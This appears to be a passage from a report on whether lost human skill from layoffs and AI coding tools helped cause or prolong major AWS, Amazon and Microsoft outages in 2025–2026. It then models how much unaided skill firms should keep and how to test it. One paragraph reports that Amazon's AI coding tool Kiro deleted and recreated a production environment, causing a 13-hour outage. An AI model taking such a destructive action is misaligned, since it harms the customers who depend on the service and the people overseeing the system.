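Amazon and Microsoft have cut staff and adopted AI coding tools without running an experiment like the one Gan and Gan propose. As a result, public debate about whether their engineers have lost skill is based mostly on outages, when automatic repair fails and people have to take over.

Lost skill could cause an outage if nobody at the company recognizes that a change is dangerous, and it could prolong one if nobody recognizes the fault. Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a power cut shuts down a data center. An engineer who has restarted it before could do so again in one hour, but she has left, and her replacement needs five. The lost skill adds four hours to an outage it did not cause.

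### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On the night of October 19, 2025, its services in northern Virginia began to fail, taking down apps such as Snapchat and Fortnite. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the outage to a latent race condition, a flaw that causes problems only when programs happen to act in a particular order.

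The flaw was in the automation that maintains the network address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program, the Planner, regularly issues a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the service can survive the loss of a copy. That night they interfered with one another:

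1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner issued many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted out-of-date plans, including the old one that was now in use.

DynamoDB's address was now blank, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair the record by hand.

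| Hours and minutes from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:50 | Engineers identify the address records as the source |
| 2:37 | Engineers finish restoring the records |
| 4:26 | After trying several other remedies, engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages rented servers |
| 5:40 | Customers can start new servers again, though many requests still fail |
| 10:48 | New servers receive their network settings at normal speed |
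| 14:32 | The outage ends |

Most of the outage came after the original fault had ended. The system that manages AWS's rented servers must use DynamoDB to renew a lease on each physical machine every few minutes. Leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this.

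Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, blamed the outage on the departure of experts in an article for The Register. Landymore's *AWS Outage That Took Down Internet Came After Amazon Fired Tons of Workers* quotes his complaint that AWS's engineers "did not know what was breaking for a patently absurd length of time". Quinn argued that new hires can understand network addresses but won't remember which seemingly unrelated system played a part in earlier outages. The A.V. Club's *AWS outage puts a spotlight on Amazon's AI-related layoffs* reports that he blamed layoffs, high staff turnover and resentment of Amazon's return-to-office policy.

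AWS had cut at least hundreds of jobs that July, but it is unclear which ones. Cybernews' *AWS outage* reports at least 27,000 layoffs across Amazon since 2022, including senior engineers. Its figure for planned cuts among AWS's principal engineers comes from a rumor on social media. Amazon announced 14,000 further job cuts after the outage, so that announcement cannot have contributed to it (Wilkins, 2025, *Amazon Denies That AWS Just Went Down Again After Mass Layoffs*). Chief executive Andy Jassy attributed those cuts to the extra people and layers that a company accumulates when it grows fast, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025). AWS's own account of the outage covers the software but not staffing.

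The timeline gives Quinn's argument limited support. Finding the source took 50 minutes, about 6 percent of the outage. Recognizing the fault at once might have saved more time than that, because fewer leases would have expired before DynamoDB came back, and the pile-up might have been smaller or never happened. Experience could also have helped in the 109 minutes between the repair of the address records and the restarts that worked, when engineers were improvising a procedure. But a lack of such experience would count as lost skill only if AWS had once employed people who knew how to recover from such a collapse, and nobody has shown that it did.

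There is even less evidence that lost skill caused the failure. AWS does not say when the race condition entered its software, and if it was there before the layoffs, the experienced engineers had missed it too.

### Amazon's AI-assisted changes

Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours in March 2026, and the company blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". The following week, its e-commerce engineers met to discuss a series of outages. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026) reports that a briefing note for the meeting, seen by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one did widespread damage. The contributing factors listed in the note included new uses of generative AI for which good practice and safeguards were not fully in place.

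At the same time, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. According to the Financial Times report, reposted by SoylentNews (2026), the note did not identify the incidents, so it is impossible to tell how many involved AI or whether the six-hour failure was one of them.

The report does describe one AI-related incident at AWS. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers use to calculate their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was unavailable for 13 hours. Amazon called this an "extremely limited event" that affected one service in parts of mainland China. According to PC Gamer, the company tends to attribute such incidents to the tool having too many permissions. Granting too many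 permissions is a failure of safeguards, and a highly skilled team could make the same mistake with an unfamiliar tool.

By then Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, including 16,000 in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that because of the cuts, their units faced more "Sev2s" (incidents that need a rapid response to prevent an outage) each day. Amazon disputed that job cuts had caused more outages.

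Even if the engineers are right, layoffs could have this effect for reasons other than lost skill. If 100 engineers handle 20 incidents a day and 20 of the engineers leave, each remaining engineer has to handle 25 percent more, even if the number of incidents stays the same. They may know exactly what to do but lack the time to do it. More code changes could also cause more incidents, even if each change is no riskier than before.

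The approval rule relies on senior engineers' skill and takes up their time. Suppose a senior engineer approves the work of five juniors, each of whom submits four AI-assisted changes a day. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, approvals take five hours a day. If layoffs leave that engineer with ten juniors, careful reviews would take ten hours a day, which would likely lead to the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

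### Microsoft 365, November 2026

The Microsoft outage lasted longer than the one at AWS. From November 12 to 13, 2026, most affected users could not open their email in Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that the active impact lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC to 16:10 UTC the next day.

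Microsoft blamed a defect in its networking gateway, the servers that connect users to its online services. Engineers had introduced the defect in July with a fix for an earlier problem. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, the change spread over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without harm. Under certain loads, however, it made processes on a server compete for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding. Newer machines with more processor cores were more vulnerable, but Microsoft had run its load tests on older, weaker ones.

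Two other events set off the defect. About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams messaging service switched to the gateway that Exchange Online uses, which added load. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was also out of service for an unrelated reason. When servers began to fail at the busiest time of the American day, the traffic system sent their users to healthy servers, as it normally does, and those servers then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. The barriers between regions that should have contained the damage failed because of a separate problem.

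| Hours and minutes from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:00 | Engineers realize that servers are failing, and that traffic has not risen overall |
| 5:40 | Restarts and attempts to bypass the faulty parts have not worked |
| 8:10 | Engineers identify the competing processes |
| 15:00 | Engineers reverse the July change on part of the gateway |
| 17:40 | Services begin to stabilize |
| 23:50 | Active impact ends |

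Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports Microsoft executive vice-president Charles Lamanna's explanation for the slow repair. Waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed servers that came back. The company's automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure, and its usual methods could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old. Engineers had to write an update and apply it to groups of servers. Each server needed five steps, including two restarts, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which draws on the company's final report.

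Gongloff (2026) reports in *Microsoft discovers AI can’t keep the email going* that Microsoft offered buyouts to 7 percent of staff in May, cut another 2 percent in July and offered buyouts to 27 percent in October. Gongloff describes this as sacrificing a third of the workforce, but that counts everyone who received an offer as gone. Staff had until December 9 to decide on the October offer, according to a Hindustan Times analysis of the outage, so many of those who would accept it were probably still at work in November. The same analysis estimates that Microsoft let about 8,000 people go over the past year. That is roughly 4 percent of its workforce, though the figure may leave out people who accepted the May buyout.

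Several commentators suspected that Microsoft had lost expertise. HeadTopics' *Pemangkasan Pegawai di Microsoft, FAA, dan Apple Terkait Gangguan Teknologi AS 2026* (2026), an article in Indonesian, reports the engineer Liz Fong-Jones's view that experienced people are the last layer of defense in a complex system and that layoffs tend to weaken that layer. It adds that no direct evidence shows layoffs caused any of that month's outages. The blogger behind Rands in Repose, who has run online services, was "certain" that recent layoffs had removed people who knew how things worked and had never written it down. Gongloff thought it was impossible to say whether the missing employees would have made a difference.

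In a November 13 statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue*, Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and any role for "AI / agents". The final report also ruled out AI tools. Nickelsburg, in *As Microsoft services return online, company says outage wasn't caused by AI*, reads the statement as an answer to rumors about AI and the layoff of experienced workers, but the quoted statements do not mention layoffs. The columnist Michael Hiltzik writes in the Los Angeles Times' *Who’s to blame for tech outages?* (2026) that Microsoft did not reply when he asked whether the outage reflected managerial incompetence.

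The claim that lost skill slowed the repair is more plausible here than at AWS. Engineers needed more than eight hours, about a third of the outage, to find the competing processes. Someone who knew the gateway well might have suspected them sooner. After that, much of the delay came from updating and restarting servers. An expert could not have shortened that work much, but might have thought of a faster method.

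If missing expertise helped cause the outage, it most likely did so through the decision to test only on older hardware. Linking that decision to the cuts would require evidence from Microsoft's records that the company had previously tested such changes on its newest machines, or that someone who would have insisted on doing so had left. The change began rolling out in July, so engineers probably wrote and tested most of it before the July layoffs took effect. Only departures after the May buyout offer, or earlier ones, could easily have affected it.

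### Comprehension debt

The analysis in Hindustan Times raises another possibility, that companies now run code no engineer ever fully understood. The accumulation of such code is called comprehension debt. Shailesh Dhuri, who heads a research firm, explains that it builds up when a system changes faster than people can learn how it works. AI agents make this more likely because they can write code faster than people can study it. The code works until an unusual case breaks it, and engineers then have to work out what it does before they can repair it.

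A hypothetical team writes 100 changes a week and understands all of them. With AI it writes 200 but still has time to study only 100. After a year, it has 5,200 changes that nobody can explain. If the AI's code is as reliable as the team's own, the number of faults doubles because there is twice as much code. If finding a fault takes one hour in code that somebody understands and five hours in code that nobody does, the average time to find a fault in that year's code rises from one hour to three. The team therefore spends six times as long on diagnosis.

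These engineers never learned how one particular system works, though their general ability may be as good as ever. Similarly, the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned less about a new library when AI wrote their code. This is deskilling for the task of repairing that system. Comprehension debt can also arise without AI, when the author of a program leaves or when separate programs interact in a way nobody foresaw, as AWS's Enactors did.

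Some evidence suggests that AI-written changes are not more faulty. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later undid did not rise. That share should have risen if carelessness or poor understanding had been letting many more bad changes through.

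The finding is evidence against the simplest worry, that more AI code means worse code. But because output doubled, a constant share means twice as many reverted changes. If the firm used to revert 20 changes out of 1,000, it now reverts 40 out of 2,000, and somebody has to notice and undo each one. Reversions also count only the faults that people have found, so Microsoft's July change would have counted as a success for more than three months. A developer can undo a change without understanding it, so the share of reversions is a poor guide to how long the same people would take to diagnose a fault in code that they could not simply undo.

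Neither of the two large outages is a known example of comprehension debt from AI. PC Gamer says that AI coding tools did not cause the AWS outage of October 2025, and Microsoft denies that they played any part in its own. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft announced early in its outage that it had "fully resolved" the problem, which is some evidence that its engineers did not understand their system. But the preliminary report suggests a simpler reason for such a mistake, since some servers recovered and then failed again when traffic returned.

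### Patches, old equipment and busy weeks

The Microsoft outage began an unusual run of failures. Within a week, the FAA, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had system problems. By one researcher's count, it was the worst run since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026). A security specialist quoted in the article warns that timing alone does not establish a common cause.

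Hurried security patches are a strong rival explanation for some of these failures. AI tools have become good at finding software weaknesses, so companies have far more to fix. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 addressed 1,235 weaknesses, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Installing a fix quickly risks breaking a company's systems, but testing it properly first leaves them exposed for longer. The people who do this work often also have to replace old systems and deliver new AI projects, and in most companies nobody decides which comes first. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patching brought down a classified NSA network on November 17, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

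This explanation does not fit the Microsoft outage well, because the company rolled out the July change over several weeks and the fault appeared months later. The explanation is also not fully separate from staff cuts, since a company with fewer engineers has less time to test each patch. But in that case the cuts do harm by overloading people, and the remedy is more time or more staff, not retraining.

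Hiltzik blames the outages on companies putting off maintenance of old systems because it costs money and brings no quick profit. His explanation fits the FAA outage best. Observer reports that a contractor was replacing copper lines with fiber when a newly installed router flooded the air traffic network. The failure stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. His explanation fits the Microsoft outage less well, because the newest servers were the most vulnerable and the defect was only a few months old.

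Timing and publicity may also have made November look worse. Rands in Repose points out that companies make many complicated changes in the two or three weeks before Black Friday to prepare for holiday traffic. Hiltzik thinks that some of the outages would hardly have made the news if they had happened two weeks earlier. The public can also blame the wrong company, especially one known for layoffs. On October 29, 2025, thousands of people reported a new AWS outage, but Wilkins notes that the failure was at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

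Large automated services also failed in similar ways before the recent cuts. In September 2020, a latent defect in Microsoft's release system sent an update straight to all its users, bypassing the usual tests. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that the automatic reversal then failed, and engineers had to change the settings by hand. The same combination of a latent defect, a failed safeguard and a failed recovery tool appeared again in November 2026.

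### How to tell whether lost skill was to blame

Lost skill caused an outage only if the company once had people who would probably have caught the flaw, and lost them or their skill before the flaw got through. It slowed the repair only if the engineers on duty took longer than their predecessors would have with the same fault and tools. There is little public information on any of these points.

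| Evidence | What would point to lost skill | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the flaw | Reviewers used to catch flaws of this kind, and those reviewers had left | AWS gives no date; Microsoft's flaw dates from July 2026, and its tests used older hardware |
| Time to diagnose | Engineers take longer than they did with similar faults before the cuts | 50 minutes at AWS; about eight hours at Microsoft |
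| Who was on call | Less experienced engineers handled the incident, and experienced ones solve similar incidents faster | Neither company's account gives the engineers' experience |
| Repeat incidents | A known fault returns after the people who fixed it have left | Both companies have had earlier outages, mostly with different causes |
| Other companies | Results get worse at companies that cut staff, compared with those that did not | No systematic comparison |

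The two diagnosis times are hard to interpret without earlier incidents to compare them with. In 2020, Microsoft's engineers knew within five minutes that something was wrong, but noticing a failure is easier than explaining it. The cause is also easier to find when an update breaks a service immediately than when the faulty change has been running for three months. A fair comparison would match incidents by how recent the faulty change was and how many systems failed, and would count only the time before engineers found the cause.

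Knowing who was on call would help distinguish lost knowledge from understaffing. If three engineers who had worked on the gateway for years were on duty and still needed eight hours, the fault was probably hard for anyone. If nobody on duty knew the gateway, but the person they finally phoned recognized the problem in ten minutes, the company still had the knowledge and had scheduled its shifts badly. Lost skill becomes likely only if the person they needed had left, or had stopped working on the system and forgotten it. The companies could test for lost skill by giving a recording of the incident to former engineers who had not followed the news.

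A repeat incident is informative if the same fault comes back. According to Cybernews, AWS also had failures of its address system in 2021 and 2023. The first came before the layoffs Cybernews counts, which began in 2022, and such a failure can have many causes. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB outage in the same region. Microsoft had other failures in 2026. Gongloff mentions a July bug that cut off an Azure data center, and Messageware (2026), which sells security products for Microsoft email, describes an outage of roughly 48 hours that began on August 31 with an authentication setting. Three serious failures in five months may indicate a general decline, but their reported causes differ, so they do not show that engineers forgot a lesson.

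Major outages are too few for reliable statistics, and AWS publishes reports only on events with broad and significant effects on customers. Smaller incidents, such as Amazon's Sev2s, would be more useful evidence, just as leaks were at the Texas City refinery. Amazon could test its engineers' complaint by comparing units that lost many people with units that lost few, and by counting incidents per code change as well as per day. If engineers with the same workload as before took longer to resolve each incident, that would be better evidence of lost skill than a rise in the number of incidents.

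HeadTopics lists staff cuts at most of the organizations that had outages in November, but the list is weak evidence that the cuts led to outages. JPMorgan's 244 layoffs went with the closing of a call center, and United's total workforce had grown by 5.4 percent. The list also starts from organizations that had outages, which repeats the hindsight problem of accident inquiries. If 15 of 20 companies with outages had cut staff, but so had 60 of 80 companies without outages, the share would be 75 percent in both groups, and companies that cut staff would be no more likely to have had an outage than those that didn't.

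A better comparison would track both kinds of company, starting before the cuts. Suppose the typical time to diagnose a fault rises from 40 to 60 minutes at companies that cut engineers, and from 40 to 55 minutes at similar companies that did not. Most of the increase would come from something both groups share, such as more complicated software or more patches. At most five of the 20 extra minutes could be due to the cuts, and some of that might come from tiredness or overload rather than lost skill.

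## How much skill to keep and how to check it

A company that has lost a skill does not always need it back. Few accountants can do long division quickly, and no employer pays them to practice, because a calculator is more accurate, seldom breaks, and is easy to replace. The general argument for letting a skill go has three premises:

1. The tool does the task better on average than people do.
2. The tool rarely fails.
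3. When it fails, another check, a safe pause or outside help is available in time.

### When a skill can go

The first premise is often true. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger. Keeping a weaker person involved can therefore reduce accuracy as well as cost money. But the premise compares people with a working tool. When the tool fails, even a mediocre operator may be much better than none.

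The second premise is hard to establish from a short record, for the same reason that a few years without an accident are weak evidence of safety. How rarely a failure happens also has to be weighed against the harm it does, since one $40 million failure every 20 years costs as much on average as losing $2 million every year. And somebody has to notice the failure. Gan and Gan recommend testing an automated checker regularly on new cases from current work, because a falling score can be a sign that it has stopped catching errors while it still appears to run normally.

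The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If a company can always pause safely, even frequent failures only delay its work, and it may need little or no human skill in reserve. But each of the three kinds of protection can fail. A second check is useless if it fails along with the first, as when two AI reviewers rely on the same incorrect reference document. A software team can safely delay a new feature for a week, but not a fix for a weakness that attackers are already using. Outside help may be busy. Suppose 20 companies use the same checker and rely on one consultancy that can help three at a time. The consultancy can handle failures that come one by one, but if the checker fails at all 20 companies at once, 17 have to wait.

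All three premises can hold for a process plant with a cheap, reliable automatic shutdown, or for a team that checks nonurgent software updates and can postpone them until its checker is available again. They can also hold for one group of people because another group keeps the skill. Singh and colleagues note that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers and call a remote specialist when the road is ambiguous. Passengers don't need to know how to drive, but Waymo still needs specialists who can judge a confusing road.

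Where the third premise fails, a company can keep some skill without giving up the better tool. In the simulation by Gan and Gan, organizations with better checkers chose to keep less skill. Gan and Gan also calculated the cost of requiring an organization to be able to detect at least half of all errors whenever its checker failed. This requirement added nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers. It added about 15 percent with the strongest, but the total was still a third lower than with the next-best checker.

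### Why companies keep too little

Singh and colleagues model a company's decision over two periods. The AI outperforms the worker but can fail, in which case the worker does the job alone. In the first period, the company decides how much of the work to route through the worker. More involvement lowers output in that period but leaves the worker more skilled in the second.

The company benefits from that skill only when the AI fails, and maintaining it lowers output and raises wages. The company therefore aims for a worker who is just good enough. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the AI can complete 60 percent of the standard workload in the second period and has a 35 percent chance of failing. Under the paper's formula, the company's target is a worker who can complete about 25 percent of the workload without AI. If the company expected a 30 percent chance of failure, the target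 would be only 8 percent, and if it expected a 10 percent chance, it would provide no practice. The target in this example falls much faster than the failure rate, although the numbers are invented and few companies would tolerate such an unreliable tool.

Greater reliability also makes a skill harder to maintain, because the worker gets fewer chances to do the job alone. In the model, a worker's skill stays level when this share of the work goes through the worker:

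share of work = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here γ is the rate at which skill erodes, φ is the rate of learning, and π is the chance that the AI fails. In the example, γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5, so the share is 57 percent when the AI fails 45 percent of the time and 92 percent when it fails 5 percent of the time.

The model assumes that the work is no harder during a failure than on an ordinary day. If Bainbridge is right that takeover usually demands more skill, the company should maintain a higher level of skill than the formula gives.

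A company may also ignore the part of the benefit that goes to others. Suppose a year of practice costs $100,000 and prevents $180,000 of expected harm. If customers bear 70 percent of the harm, the company saves only $54,000 and has no financial reason to pay for the practice. This is why the organization that bore only 30 percent of the harm in Gan and Gan's simulation kept so little skill. Making the company liable for the harm to customers would correct that incentive.

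Staff turnover has a similar effect. If the company bears all the harm but half of its practiced workers will leave before the next failure, it can expect to gain only $90,000. The other half of the benefit goes to their next employers. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that companies in a competitive market would not pay for training in skills that workers can use anywhere, because a trained worker can demand a higher wage from any employer. Workers would pay for the training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned.

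Singh and colleagues model this problem with two identical companies that pay the same wage for the same skill. When workers care little about what a job teaches them, each company provides no more practice than it would if they could not leave, and usually less. One company may also benefit from training that the other provides. In one example, a company that involves its workers fully earns 7.465 per worker, while one that gives them no practice earns 7.732, because trained workers later move between the two. The example assumes an AI that fails 72 percent of the time in the first period, so the gap of about 4 percent is not a forecast.

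Turnover can also give companies a reason to provide more practice. If workers choose jobs largely for the skills they will gain, a company can use practice to attract them. It then tends to give more practice to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future wages most. A company whose workers cannot leave instead gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they are the cheapest to bring up to an adequate level. The paper does not measure how strongly real workers respond to offers of practice.

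### The skill reserve

A skill reserve is the unaided skill that an organization keeps for when its automated system fails. The reserve has to last until help arrives, because training that starts on the day of a failure cannot improve that day's decisions.

Gan and Gan give a simple way to calculate its size. Suppose a company needs a skill level of 1 throughout a failure, 90 percent of skill survives each period, and newly started training first helps four periods after the failure begins. The company has to get through the first period and the next three with the skill it already has. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729. To have 1 left in the last of those periods, it must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general:

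starting skill = required skill / *q*^(*L* − 1)

Here *q* is the share of skill that survives each period, and *L* is the number of periods before new training helps. The table gives the starting skill needed to meet a requirement of 1.

| Periods before new training helps | 95% survives each period | 90% survives | 80% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.37 | 1.95 |
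| 8 | 1.43 | 2.09 | 4.77 |
| 12 | 1.76 | 3.19 | 11.64 |

The 90 percent is an assumption, but it is close to the share of their accuracy that recently trained people kept each month in experiments. At that rate, a company that needs a year to train a replacement should keep about three times the skill it needs during a failure. It may do better to shorten the training or arrange outside help.

Training already under way reduces the reserve the company needs. If trainees who will add 0.2 units of skill are due to finish two periods after the failure begins, the company in the four-period example can start with 1.125 units of skill instead of 1.372. The reserve can also be smaller if people regain skill by doing the work during the failure, or if the failure cannot last the full four periods. But because a failure could begin at any time, the company must always hold the reserve.

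The formula suits a large staff better than a small one because its answer can include a fraction of a person, such as 1.372 experts. If one expert is enough and each has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any period, a plant that starts with two has a 7 percent chance of having none after three periods. If it starts with three, the chance falls to 2 percent. A small plant therefore has to decide what risk of having no experts it will accept.

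### Testing people without the tool

To find out whether its reserve is large enough, a company has to test people without the tool, on new cases whose correct answers it already knows. Real errors may be too rare to supply enough cases, so testers can plant errors in work they have already verified. Software engineers have planted faults in programs for testing since the 1970s. The test should also include unfamiliar cases if the tool is likely to fail when the work changes, and a time limit if people would have to decide quickly.

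Mitchell and colleagues propose a related test for people who supervise AI agents. A company would plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers may miss errors in the agent's output without having lost skill, so the company should compare the results with a test done without the agent. A reviewer who finds 80 percent of errors when working alone but only 50 percent in the agent's output still has the skill but isn't using it fully.

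Both kinds of test have drawbacks. Planted errors show only whether people catch the kinds of error the tester thought of. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. People may also learn to look for planted errors and pay less attention to everything else.

Testers need to count false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer who rejects everything finds every error. The sensitivity index *d′*, introduced earlier as the distance between faulty and sound cases, combines the two:

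*d′* = z(share of errors found) − z(share of sound cases wrongly rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who finds 50 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound cases has a *d′* of 1.645. Another who finds 80 percent of errors but wrongly rejects 30 percent of sound cases has a *d′* of 1.37. The second reviewer finds more errors but is worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones.

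A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases cannot detect a small yearly loss of skill. Suppose the first reviewer gets no practice and loses 15 percent of trained skill in a year. Their *d′* falls by about 0.12, so at the same false-alarm rate they would find about 45 of the 100 errors instead of 50. Chance alone typically moves a count of 50 up or down by five. False alarms add even more uncertainty because there are so few of them. If the reviewer happens to reject three sound cases instead of five, their measured *d′* rises by 0.24, twice the true loss.

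Gan and Gan put the standard error of *d′* in such a test at about 0.25, taking both sources of chance into account. To detect the one-year loss reliably, a company would need about 7,000 cases of each kind in each test, or the combined results of about 70 similar reviewers who each judged 100 of each kind. If it waited until five years had passed without practice, *d′* would have fallen by about 0.49, and tests with 400 cases of each kind would be enough.

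The smaller test is more useful for checking people against a standard. To find 90 percent of errors with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, a reviewer needs a *d′* of 2.93. The first reviewer's true score is more than five standard errors below that, so a test with 100 cases of each kind would almost certainly reveal the shortfall. A company can therefore learn that its reserve is too small long before it can measure how fast it is shrinking.

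Applied to the same results, the formula for *d′*² given earlier gives the first reviewer 2.46 units of trained skill, well short of the 8.31 that the 90 percent standard requires. If the company had to wait four periods for new training and the reviewer lost 10 percent of their skill in each, the reviewer would need to start with 11.4 units. Accepting 20 percent false alarms during a failure would lower the requirement from 8.31 to 4.26, before any allowance for the wait.

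### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

A company that finds a shortfall in skill can sometimes use exercises instead of bringing back all of the old work. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis in which medical training with simulators and deliberate practice produced better results for specific skills than traditional clinical training. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people regularly work without AI, or alternate between doing the same task with and without it. Singh and colleagues report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. Practice like this usually lowers output at first, as restoring maintenance does, so managers may be tempted to drop it unless a rule requires it.

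US nuclear regulations contain one of the most complete sets of practice rules. To keep an active license, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practice specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. This practice matters because an operator could complete all the required shifts without seeing a serious fault. However, the rules do not specify how many faults an operator must be able to recognize unaided.

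US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A pilot can meet this minimum without flying by hand at cruising altitude or navigating without the flight computer, two of the skills in which earlier studies and accident investigations found weaknesses. The minimum is also low for landing skill. Haslbeck and colleagues tested long-haul captains who were landing about three times as often as the rule requires, and about a quarter of them strayed outside the limits for a license test.

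In January 2013, the FAA cited a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. A joint working group of government and industry made a similar recommendation that September. But a 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether its advice had changed anything. The agency also had no process to make sure that pilots trained to use automation stayed proficient at flying by hand.

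The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to Gan and Gan, the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without the AI.

Gan and Gan suggest that organizations adapt the reactor rules for people who check automated work. Each reviewer would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take periodic tests, and return to reviewing under supervision after falling below the minimum. The organization would set the minimum by finding out how much practice people need to meet its detection standard. Nobody has tested such a scheme over several years, so the right amount of practice for most jobs is unknown.

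### Reviewing staff cuts in advance

Rules that require practice maintain the skill of people who stay, but a company can also lose its reserve of skill through layoffs or a smaller training budget. US chemical plants already have to review the safety effects of changes to their chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. BP did no such reviews of the budget cuts, staff reductions and reorganizations at its Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) concluded that these reviews would have made the disaster less likely.

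In 2007 the Board asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to require reviews of three more kinds of change: major reorganizations such as mergers, changes in staffing levels or staff experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts. A 2002 survey had found that only 44 percent of chemical processing companies included organizational changes in their reviews.

OSHA replied that its standard already covered such changes and offered to explain this in a memorandum to its regional administrators. CSB rejected the offer because a memorandum is less permanent than a change to the regulation, and because a company could argue on appeal that the existing wording had not given it fair warning (*Recommendations Status Change Summary*, 2013).

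By March 2025, this was the only one of the Board's 26 Texas City recommendations still open. That September, OSHA moved its planned revision of the standard to its list of long-term actions, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The revision was still on that list in the 2026 agenda summarized by the law firm Orr & Reno, so OSHA expected to take no new action on it within 12 months.

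California has filled part of the gap for its oil refineries. Under a rule published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, a refinery must make a written assessment before it cuts staffing, lowers employees' classifications, changes the length of shifts or increases workers' responsibilities by 15 percent or more. The rule covers changes lasting more than 90 days in operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response. The assessment must consider employees' training, experience and expertise, and the refinery manager or a deputy must certify that it is accurate. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Change* (2024) describes a similar county requirement, which also covers temporary staffing changes made to prepare for a strike.

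These local rules are narrower than the Board's proposal. If an expert retires and the refinery hires a beginner at the same grade, neither the staffing level nor the classification changes, so the California rule would probably not require an assessment. The Board's proposal would, because it includes changes in staff experience. It would also cover a cut to the training budget, even if every operator's job stayed the same.
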